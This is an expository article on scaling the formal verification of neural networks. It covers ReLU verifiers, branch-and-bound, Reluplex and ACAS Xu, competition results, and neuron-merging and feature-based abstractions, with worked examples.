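# Using human-meaningful features to scale the formal verification of neural networks

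## What neural network verification proves, and why large networks defeat it

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot establish this when the set is infinite, as it usually is, because tests cover only finitely many inputs. Engineers want such proofs for networks that advise pilots, steer vehicles or balance power grids. In the worst case, the computation required doubles with each neuron whose behaviour is uncertain, so a method that verifies a network of a few hundred neurons in seconds can fail on a larger one.

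One proposal for reducing the computation needed for verification is to analyze the network in terms of features. These are properties of the input, such as the presence of wheels, that one can read from the network's internal values. A few dozen features might then replace many thousands of neurons in the analysis. Judging this proposal requires knowing what a verifier proves and which steps take the most computation.

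### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), which becomes the input of the next layer. In a ReLU network, every activation function is either the identity or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. The values that a layer's neurons take on a given input are the layer's activations. Verification is difficult because we don't know which neurons are active. If we did, the whole network would reduce to a single linear function, which is easy to reason about.

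A specification is a checkable statement that whenever an input meets one condition, the network's output meets another. The inputs that meet the first condition form the region the proof must cover. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample by combining the network's equations, the input condition and the negation of the output condition, then looking for values that satisfy all of them at once. If no such values exist, the specification holds throughout the region.

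A verifier is sound if it never certifies a specification that the network violates, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every specification it accepts as input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and compute

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
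- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

At most one hidden neuron is above zero for any given input, and the output y is the distance |x1 − x2|, which never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove this bound from the weights.

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y ≤ 2 but does not show whether y ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic does not track the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs, so it adds two maxima that never occur together.

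Splitting the region along the line x1 = x2 gives two cases. Where x1 ≥ x2, the first neuron passes its input through and the second outputs 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. Where x1 ≤ x2, by the same argument, y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Current tools replace intervals with straight-line bounds, which lose less information. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two neurons gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, which proves y ≤ 1 without a split. But at x1 = x2 = 0 the output is 0 and the bound still allows 1, so the method cannot prove that y ≤ x1 + x2, which is also true. This is easy to prove after the split, since where x1 ≥ x2, for instance, y = x1 − x2 ≤ x1 + x2.

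Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle whether the specification holds, it splits the problem, either into cases where one ReLU is active or inactive or by cutting an input range in half. It then computes new bounds for each part, drops the parts where they prove the specification, and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain or it finds a counterexample.

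### How the cases multiply

Bounds also show which neurons need no split. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the region is always active there, and one whose input stays negative is always inactive. Every other ReLU is undecided, and N undecided ReLUs give up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive neurons. The small network above has two undecided ReLUs and therefore four combinations, two of which (both active, both inactive) occur only on the line x1 = x2. A network with 300 undecided ReLUs has up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

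The difficulty comes more from the undecided neurons than from the function the network computes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a program called Relusplitter that takes a network and a property and builds a second network. The second network computes exactly the same function, but neurons that were decided in the first are now undecided. The property holds for the second network exactly when it holds for the first, but it is harder to verify.

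A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the explosion in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given specification is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network. To prove hardness, the paper translates a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) by "or", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. If true is 1 and false is 0, then negation is 1 − x, and 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one of a clause's three entries is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of n clause outputs reaches n only when every clause is true. The inputs must also be restricted to 0 or 1. The expression printed in the paper to do this also admits every value in between,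 but one ReLU repairs the argument, since on the range from 0 to 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends.

A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would thus solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows of a method that can. This applies to the worst case; trained networks may be easier to verify, and practical verifiers rely on that.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which handled networks about ten times larger, and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics. An array of 45 small networks could replace it in under 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding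 aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, splitting on a neuron only after repairing its pair five times. This lazy splitting saves work because most neurons never need a split. Reluplex also tightens the variables' bounds during the search, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to determine the rest.

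The proofs still took hours. Reluplex needed 7.8 hours, about eleven minutes per network, to show that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. It needed 50 hours and some 548,000 splits to show that one network does advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. For the properties it proved, the deepest chain of nested splits ranged from 21 to 55 (averaged where a property covered several networks), far below 300. One property was false, and the counterexample confirmed an error already seen in simulations. Reluplex ran out of time on another property, whose region was the entire input space.

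Proof time also depends on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness, which requires every input within a distance δ of a chosen point to get the same advisory as the point itself. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1 on the same 300-neuron network, because a wider region leaves more neurons undecided. Global robustness requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie in the input space. Checking it involves analyzing two copies of the network together, and Katz and colleagues succeeded only on small networks.

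### How far verifiers reach in 2026

ACAS Xu is now easy for the best tools. At the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 of its instances, including the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. They settled each instance within the 116-second limit, often in a few seconds. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors and part from better bounds. Splitting is still essential. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately plain tool, SuperSimple, which computes straight-line bounds and never splits. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while the three leading tools proved all 139.

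*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* counted more than a dozen verifiers in 2025. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool, was the strongest in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck, which the AI system Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers, came second. The table gives the best tool's result on some of the benchmarks, with one exception for the vision transformers, explained below.

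| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance check | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
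| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers settled every instance for VGG16, the largest network in the table, but left more than a third open for transformers two thousand times smaller. This is partly because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude instances that simple bounds could prove. The input regions and the networks' arithmetic explain the rest. The VGG16 specifications cover changes to the pixels of a single photograph, in some cases only one pixel, and a small enough change leaves most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive. Transformers multiply activations together and pass them through exponentials, and linear bounds approximate these operations poorly. Even the transformer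 results required shallow models with two or three layers, whereas the chatbots in daily use have billions of parameters.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it makes the network less accurate. Kaulen contributed six such image classifiers to the competition. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about them, including 14 per cent of those about the worst network. The two trained to withstand the largest changes classify only about 57 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

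Memory also limits verification. The eight highest-placed tools all ran on a machine with 24 GB of graphics memory. A linear bound on one neuron of VGG16 in terms of all the pixels has 150,528 coefficients, which take up about 0.6 MB. The network has millions of neurons, and branch-and-bound repeats the calculation for every unresolved case. Tools therefore work in batches and exploit the sparseness of convolutional layers, which uses less memory but takes longer.

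A reported proof can be wrong even when the verification algorithm is sound, because the program that implements it may have bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and 58 for another tool. On the transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the proposers had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample, so an unsound tool would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so the table shows the lower figure of 123. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

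A proof may also fail to account for rounding, because most verifiers model the network in real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's soundness was not guaranteed because the verifier itself used floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses verification of the network's actual program code, with 912 test problems on networks of up to 170,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as VGG16 has.

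Image robustness is a prominent property to verify, but competition entries also include bounds on the error of database indexes, limits on power flow in an electricity grid, and stability conditions for flight controllers. Nearly all entries concern a network's output from a single run. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a companion competition for closed-loop behaviour, in which a network steers a physical system and its outputs affect its later inputs.

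### Requirements that nobody can write over pixels

If verification were fast enough, engineers could verify any property they wanted of ACAS Xu, because its inputs are quantities they already reason about. The full property for an intruder straight ahead is that if the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the intruder's heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Anyone who knows the system can check that this is the intended property.

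A network that processes images from a car's camera takes thousands of brightness values as input. Its most important requirement might be that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in its path, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as a constraint on pixels. Bollig makes the same point about telling dogs from cats and adds that anyone who could write down the condition would probably not need the network.

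This is why local robustness dominates the image benchmarks. It requires only a photograph that a person has labelled and a permitted change to each pixel, not a definition of a pedestrian. For the vision transformers, the permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness range, or one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A proof of this kind covers only one photograph and slight variations of it, so it implies nothing about a photograph of a different pedestrian in different light.

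Some competition benchmarks avoid the problem by placing a second network in front of the one under test. In one, a generator takes five numbers (a distance and four values that control the surroundings) and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. In another, a generator draws a taxiway from the aircraft's position and heading, and feeds the image to the controller that steers the aircraft. The specification can then use metres and angles again, and the verifier has only a few inputs to vary. On the taxiway benchmark, nine tools settled all 60 instances.

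One paper on text uses a geometric substitute instead. It rephrases a sentence in many ways, converts each version into a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them all as the region in which the classifier must not change its answer. Of 1,080 such specifications, 662 were false. It is hard to say whether those failures matter, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The generators have the opposite weakness. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a pedestrian whom the generator never produces.

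## What an abstraction of a network is, and when a proof on it carries over

Large networks have too many cases for verifiers to check, and it is hard to state what a network should do in terms of pixels. Reasoning about a coarser description of the network could help with both problems. Researchers call such a description an abstraction, but they use the word for four different things, which differ in what they leave out and in whether a result proved on them can be false for the original network.

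### Four meanings of "abstraction"

A general-purpose solver has no built-in ReLU, so each one has to be encoded as a choice between two cases. Reluplex avoids many of these choices by treating the ReLU as a basic relation between two variables. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an example of "exploiting high-level domain-specific abstractions for efficiency". The paper compares this approach to specialised programming languages, whose compilers can optimise a program better because the code expresses the programmer's intent at a high level.

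By "abstractions", Kuper and colleagues meant a richer vocabulary for the solver, such as the ReLU relation, rather than features such as wheels or pedestrians. Features extend the idea, since a solver might also treat "wheels are present" as a single quantity instead of a pattern across thousands of neurons. But features could introduce errors that the ReLU relation does not, because a ReLU neuron satisfies that relation by construction, while features have to be found in a trained network and shown to describe it correctly.

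A numeric abstract domain is a family of simple shapes for describing sets of values. Intervals are the simplest, and the interval arithmetic of the previous section uses them. Octagons also limit the sum and difference of any two variables, and polyhedra allow any linear inequalities. If x1 and x2 are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, intervals can only describe the whole unit square, while an octagon can add that x1 − x2 = 0. This approach leaves the network unchanged and only makes the sets of values that pass through it coarser.

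An abstraction can also be a smaller network that replaces the original during the proof. Most methods build it by merging neurons. Finally, an abstraction can be a feature description, which consists of a feature map (a function that turns a layer's activations into feature values) and a rule for what can follow from those values. Merged neurons and features both discard information about the activations, so both need an argument that the proof still applies to the original network.

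### The soundness condition

Let h be the activations of a layer, and let F be the computation that turns them into the next values, which may belong to a later layer or be the network's output. The abstraction keeps only a summary of h, written s(h), and gives a set A(s(h)) of next values that it allows. The abstraction is sound on a region if

F(h) ∈ A(s(h)) for every h in the region.

The true next value always lies within what the abstraction allows. If every allowed value satisfies the specification, the true value does too, and the proof carries over. For a feature description, s is the feature map. For a merged network, the allowed set is often every number up to the smaller network's output. When a proof covers several layers, the region at each layer must contain all the activations that the earlier layers can produce from the permitted inputs.

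An abstraction can fail in two ways. If the true value falls outside the allowed set for even one h in the region, the verifier may produce a false proof, certifying a specification that the network violates. If the condition holds but the allowed set is too large, the verifier may find a spurious counterexample, which is a violation that does not occur in the original network. A spurious counterexample takes time to check but does not make any proof false. Testing the condition on many sampled activations can reveal a failure but can't rule one out.

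Spurious counterexamples are easy to recognise, because running the original network on a single input is quick. This suggests a loop:

1. Verify the abstraction. If the specification holds there, it holds for the original network, and the loop ends.
2. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the original also violates the specification, the specification is false, and the loop ends.
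3. If the counterexample is spurious, refine the abstraction by restoring some detail, and return to step 1.

This procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, was already standard for verifying other systems. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies it to networks with merged neurons. There are only finitely many mergers to undo, so the loop ends as long as the verifier finishes each round. In the worst case, refinement undoes all of them, and the verifier has to solve the full problem after spending time on the smaller ones.

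### Merging two neurons

Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and compute

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2x2)
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 + x2)
- y = h1 + h2

Both hidden neurons are always active or exactly zero here, so y = 3x1 + 3x2, which has a maximum of 6. To merge h1 and h2, take the larger of their two weights for each input and add their outgoing weights. Both larger weights are 2, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network computes

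y' = 2·ReLU(2x1 + 2x2).

For nonnegative inputs, 2x1 + 2x2 is at least as large as both x1 + 2x2 and 2x1 + x2. The merged neuron's value is therefore at least as large as that of either neuron it replaces, and y' is never below y. The maximum of y' is 8.

A verifier can now prove y ≤ 8 with one neuron instead of two. It cannot prove y ≤ 7, because y' = 8 at x1 = x2 = 1. The original network outputs 6 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the abstraction needs refinement. Because the original network has only two neurons, refinement restores it, and y ≤ 7 is then easy to prove.

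The specification y ≤ 5 is false, but the loop may need more than one round to show this. If the verifier returns x1 = x2 = 1, y also exceeds 5 on the original network, so the violation is real. If it returns x1 = x2 = 0.7, where y' is 5.6 but y is 4.2, the counterexample is spurious and the search continues.

The merger would be unsound if the inputs could be negative, because multiplying a negative number by a larger weight gives a smaller product. When x1 = −1, the merged output y' is 0 for every x2 between 0 and 1, so a verifier would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 0.5 there, although the original output y is 1 at x2 = 1. This can't happen between hidden layers, because a ReLU's output is never negative. Inputs that can be negative need to be shifted first, for example by measuring each one from its lower bound and adjusting the biases.

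### Which neurons can merge

The rule also fails if the two neurons affect the output in opposite directions. If the output above were h1 − h2, it would equal x2 − x1, which can reach 1. The outgoing weights 1 and −1 would add up to 0, so the merged output would be 0 everywhere. Elboher and colleagues prevent this by classifying neurons in two ways. An "inc" neuron raises the network's output when its value increases, and a "dec" neuron raises it when its value decreases. A "pos" neuron has only positive outgoing weights, and a "neg" neuron only negative ones.

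Neurons in a trained network often have outgoing weights of both signs, so they fit neither pos nor neg. The method therefore splits them into copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as the original neuron, but it has only some of the original's outgoing connections. The method first separates positive from negative outgoing weights, then works backwards from the output, separating connections to inc neurons from connections to dec neurons. The resulting network computes the same function with up to four times as many hidden neurons.

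The method can merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and class. It adds their outgoing weights and, from each pair of incoming weights, keeps the larger for inc neurons and the smaller for dec neurons, so that the output cannot decrease. If the method merges everything it can, at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer.

This construction works for specifications of the form y ≤ c, because y' bounds y only from above. More complicated specifications need extra neurons that turn them into this form. For example, ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) is positive exactly when y2 exceeds y1 or y3. The abstraction then depends on the specification, and Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) object in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* that it cannot be reused for anything else.

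When a counterexample is spurious, the method must choose which merger to undo. Elboher and colleagues run both networks on the counterexample and compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. They multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, and restore the neuron with the largest product.

### How much time merging saves

The first results were mixed. Elboher and colleagues added merging to Marabou, a verifier that finds exact answers, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 20 hours per question. On 90 questions about safety properties, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. For the questions both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds (almost 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds. On 900 robustness questions, Marabou solved fewer with merging (805) than without it (893), though merging cut the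 median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds for the questions both versions solved.

The size of the final network does not fully explain these gains. For the robustness questions, the abstract networks had an average of 104 neurons when the loop ended, compared with 310 in the original (counting inputs and outputs). For the safety properties, they averaged 385, more than the original. The preliminary splitting had quadrupled the size of the hidden layers, and refinement had undone many of the mergers. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these larger networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

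Later methods are designed to avoid both the initial growth and the repeated refinement. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) shows that neurons need to be split only into inc and dec, so splitting at most doubles the network. Its tool, NARv, can also remove a neuron, using bounds on the neuron's value to keep the abstraction sound. In the example above, h2 never exceeds 3, so replacing it with the constant 3 gives h1 + 3, which is at most 6, so a single neuron is enough to prove y ≤ 7. Restoring neurons in the wrong order can make the abstraction unsound, so NARv tracks which restorations depend on others. NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3 per cent with Marabou and up to 78.0 per cent with Planet, another exact verifier. It was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the 2019 method.

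*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) makes the network smaller and also makes the condition for a counterexample stricter. In its example, the original network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 800. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x). At x = 20, the merged network outputs 1,400, which violates the specification, but the original outputs only 680, so the counterexample is spurious. The merged output is always at least 1,400 and the original never exceeds 714, so the merged output is always at least 686 higher. Proving that the merged output never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486 is therefore enough to verify the original network, and this holds because the merged output is at most 1,470.

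The example shows the arithmetic but not the benefit of an abstraction, because a verifier that already has the bound of 714 doesn't need one. To save work, a tool has to bound the difference between the two networks more tightly than it can bound their outputs separately. Cohen and colleagues report that their method solved significantly more questions within the time limit and needed far fewer refinements, on both ACAS Xu and handwritten-digit classifiers.

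Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, choose mergers more carefully. Their tool, ARVerifier, compares two neurons by their incoming weights, their values on selected inputs and the overlap between their ranges. The selected inputs come from an attack that searches for violations, so they tend to lie close to the boundary between two answers. ARVerifier stops merging when the abstraction would violate the specification on one of these inputs. The table gives the average number of neurons after this initial merging, before any refinement. The digit networks use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and δ is the permitted change to each pixel.

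| Benchmark | Original hidden neurons | 2019 method | NARv | ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 986 | 274 | 267 |
| Digits, 2 layers, δ = 0.02 | 512 | 1,834 | 533 | 560 |
| Digits, 2 layers, δ = 0.05 | 512 | 1,743 | 463 | 490 |
| Digits, 4 layers, δ = 0.02 | 1,024 | 2,453 | 1,132 | 998 |
| Digits, 4 layers, δ = 0.05 | 1,024 | 2,489 | 965 | 987 |
| Digits, 6 layers, δ = 0.02 | 1,536 | 4,962 | 1,684 | 1,484 |
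| Digits, 6 layers, δ = 0.05 | 1,536 | 4,627 | 1,379 | 1,473 |

ARVerifier's abstractions are at most 11 per cent smaller than the original networks, and one is larger, because most of the merging only offsets the initial doubling. The comparison with the 2019 method must use the variant that stops merging early, since full merging would leave at most 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network, not the 986 reported. Elboher and colleagues had found that variant almost always slower than full merging.

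ARVerifier reduced the total running time of α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in the 2026 competition, by 11.61 per cent, that of Verinet by 18.70 per cent and that of Marabou by 12.20 per cent. α,β-CROWN settled 323 of 336 questions with ARVerifier and 316 without it, but the combination was slower on ACAS Xu and the smallest digit networks, which α,β-CROWN already handles in seconds. The printed averages are consistent with counting each unsettled question as the full 30-minute limit. If they were calculated this way, α,β-CROWN spent about 11,400 seconds on the questions it settled with ARVerifier and 3,400 seconds on those it settled without it. The overall saving would then come from having seven fewer time-outs, so a different time limit would change the percentage.

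Liu, Dong and colleagues also report that ARVerifier improves on NARv by 26.64 per cent and on the 2019 method by 46.87 per cent. These percentages use different denominators. If the first were calculated like the second, it would be a 21 per cent reduction.

### Neurons that behave alike on sample inputs

The methods above guarantee that a merger is sound, but they may lose a lot of precision. Another approach is to merge neurons that behave alike in practice. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a network on a set of sample inputs and records each neuron's activations as a list of numbers. It then uses a clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar lists, keeps one neuron from each group, and gives that neuron the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

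Merging neurons can make a wide network much smaller. Ashok and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six hidden layers and allowed accuracy to fall by no more than one percentage point. They could remove 5.7 per cent of the neurons when each layer had 50, 30.2 per cent when it had 200 and 61.7 per cent when it had 1,000. When they merged neurons until accuracy fell to about 95 per cent, the last three hidden layers shrank to about 30 neurons each, whether each had started with 50 or 500. They conjecture that these layers carry low-dimensional information. If so, a few dozen well-chosen quantities might describe each layer, which is what a feature-level proof would need.

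But an abstraction can be unsound even when the neurons it merges behave alike on every sample. Take h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), with output h1 − h2, and suppose that x1 = x2 in every sample. Both neurons are 0 on all the samples, so the method merges them. Their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, cancel, so the merged network always outputs 0. The original network outputs x1 − x2, which ranges from −1 to 1.

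To carry a proof over to the original network, Ashok and colleagues widen the bounds at each layer by the distance between each neuron and the one that represents it. However, they define this distance on the sample inputs, so in the example it is 0 and the rule gives the same false result. A sound version would need a bound on the distance that holds throughout the region.

Even with these distances, few proofs carry over to the original network after aggressive merging. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, the incomplete verifier DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7 per cent of the neurons removed, the whole procedure, including the transfer to the original network, succeeded for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1 per cent removed, it succeeded for 63, and with 19.4 per cent removed, for none. DeepPoly still proved the smallest of these networks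 robust for 196 images, but the widened bounds were too loose for any of these proofs to carry over. An engineer could avoid the transfer by deploying the smaller network, since the proof applies to it directly.

Chau and colleagues replace a neuron with a weighted sum of several others instead of a single representative. Suppose the worked example had a third neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2). For nonnegative inputs, h3 is exactly (h1 + h2)/3, although it equals neither h1 nor h2. Their tool, LiNNA, keeps the neurons whose activations vary most across the samples, calculates the weights that best reproduce each of the others, and adjusts the outgoing connections to match.

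LiNNA removed 80 per cent of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy in networks with 400 or more neurons. An alternative that groups neurons by their incoming weights could remove only 55 per cent. On a range of digit classifiers, LiNNA's quicker version built the smaller network in 2 to 3 seconds, while DeepAbstract took 187 to 2,420 seconds. These times exclude verification, which LiNNA does not do.

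The error bound that Chau and colleagues prove covers only the sample inputs, and it grows quickly with depth. For a network of L layers it is

b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here λ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for a ReLU), ‖W‖ is the largest norm of the weight matrices, ε is the largest error in reproducing a removed neuron, and η limits how much the outgoing weights change. With λ = 1, ‖W‖ = 2.5, η = 0.5 and six layers, an error of 0.01 per neuron gives a bound of about 3 on the output error, which is often large enough to change the answer. Chau and colleagues observed much smaller errors on new inputs, which is encouraging for compression but is not a proof.

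### Keeping a range instead of a number

A merged neuron can also stay sound if its weights are ranges instead of single numbers. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) replaces each weight matrix with a set of matrices. The smaller network's output on an input v is then a set T(v) containing the output for every choice of weights. The abstraction is sound if N(v) ∈ T(v) for every v, where N is the original network. Unlike the upper bound y', T(v) covers several outputs at once and bounds them from both above and below.

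In one of their examples, the hidden neurons are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the three outputs are the sum of both neurons, the first neuron alone and the second neuron alone. The merged neuron has an incoming weight anywhere between −1 and 1. Its outgoing weights are 2 for the sum and anything between 0 and 2 for each of the other outputs. At x = 1, the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The merged network can produce them with an incoming weight of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0.

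The same merger is unsound for a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to 0. With a slope of 0.5, the true outputs at x = 1 are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged neuron has a single value and no negative outgoing weights, so the merged network's outputs can't have opposite signs. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that this kind of merging is sound if the activation function is never negative and satisfies a weak form of continuity. A function with a known lower limit can be shifted upwards to meet the first requirement. Their results are theoretical, and they report no running times.

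Verifiers can have bugs, so it helps if separate software can check their proofs, but these proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the proof into two parts. One part shows that the specification holds for a smaller network, and the other that this network over-approximates the original. Together they imply that the specification holds for the original.

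The abstraction deletes a group of neurons and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's bias. Suppose three neurons lie in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the abstraction adds that interval to the next neuron's bias. A checker can confirm this step by recalculating the ranges from the original weights, without searching for a good abstraction itself.

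The printed example shows why checking matters, because the paper gives the range of the final output as −0.05 to 0.45, but the three ranges it adds together give −0.25 to 0.65. As of the 2025 paper, the proposal had not been implemented, and the expected reduction in proof size had not been measured.

### One feature instead of two neurons

The network from the previous section that computes y = |x1 − x2| shows what merging can miss. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), both with outgoing weight 1, so they belong to the same class and can merge. The larger weight for each input is 1, and the merged network computes

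y' = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

This reaches 4 at x1 = x2 = 1, where the true output is 0. The bound of 4 is sound but looser than the bound of 2 that interval arithmetic gives for the unmerged network. Taking the larger weights removes the minus signs, so the inputs no longer cancel.

Giving the merged neuron a separate range for each weight does not help, since both weights could then be 1 and the bound would again be 4. An octagon over the weights is more precise because it preserves the fact that the two weights add up to 0 in both original neurons. The merged neuron then computes ReLU(t(x1 − x2)) for some t between −1 and 1, which limits the output to 2, still above the true maximum of 1.

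Merging works best for neurons that have similar values, but whenever one of these two is positive, the other is 0. Both depend on the input only through the difference d = x1 − x2. If d is a feature, then h1 = ReLU(d), h2 = ReLU(−d) and y = |d|. As the inputs range over the unit square, d ranges from −1 to 1, so y ≤ 1. The description allows only the true output for each value of d, so no refinement is necessary.

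The verifier still has to consider the cases d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0, so the saving is small for two neurons, but it grows with the width of the layer. If 300 ReLUs in one layer all depend on the input only through d, each switches between active and inactive at at most one value of d. These values divide the range of d into at most 301 pieces, compared with up to 2^300 combinations if the verifier treats the neurons as independent. With two features, each ReLU switches along a line in the plane, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 pieces.

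Whether d is enough also depends on the specification. The network satisfies y ≤ x1 + x2, but d does not determine x1 + x2. Proving this bound requires a second feature, s = x1 + x2, and the fact that |d| ≤ s when neither input is negative. We can read d directly from the weights of this small network, but in a trained network somebody has to find the features. If the neurons depend on those features only approximately, the allowed set must be wide enough to cover the approximation error.

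## How neurons are mapped to features

Unlike the features of the small |x1 − x2| network, those of a trained image classifier are not known in advance, so researchers estimate them from data. The result can be a box over a few neurons, a direction in activation space, or a large dictionary of learned features. Each gives a verifier a different kind of constraint.

### What a feature map is

Split a network at one of its layers. The layers up to that point, called the encoder, turn an input x into activations h, a list of n numbers. The layers after it, called the head, turn h into an answer. The feature map s takes h and returns k feature values:

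s(h) = (s1(h), …, sk(h)).

A feature value can be a number or a yes/no answer, and some maps also return "unknown". In the |x1 − x2| network, the map s(h) = h1 − h2 returns the exact difference d = x1 − x2, which neither neuron gives on its own. This works because h1 − h2 = ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d) = d.

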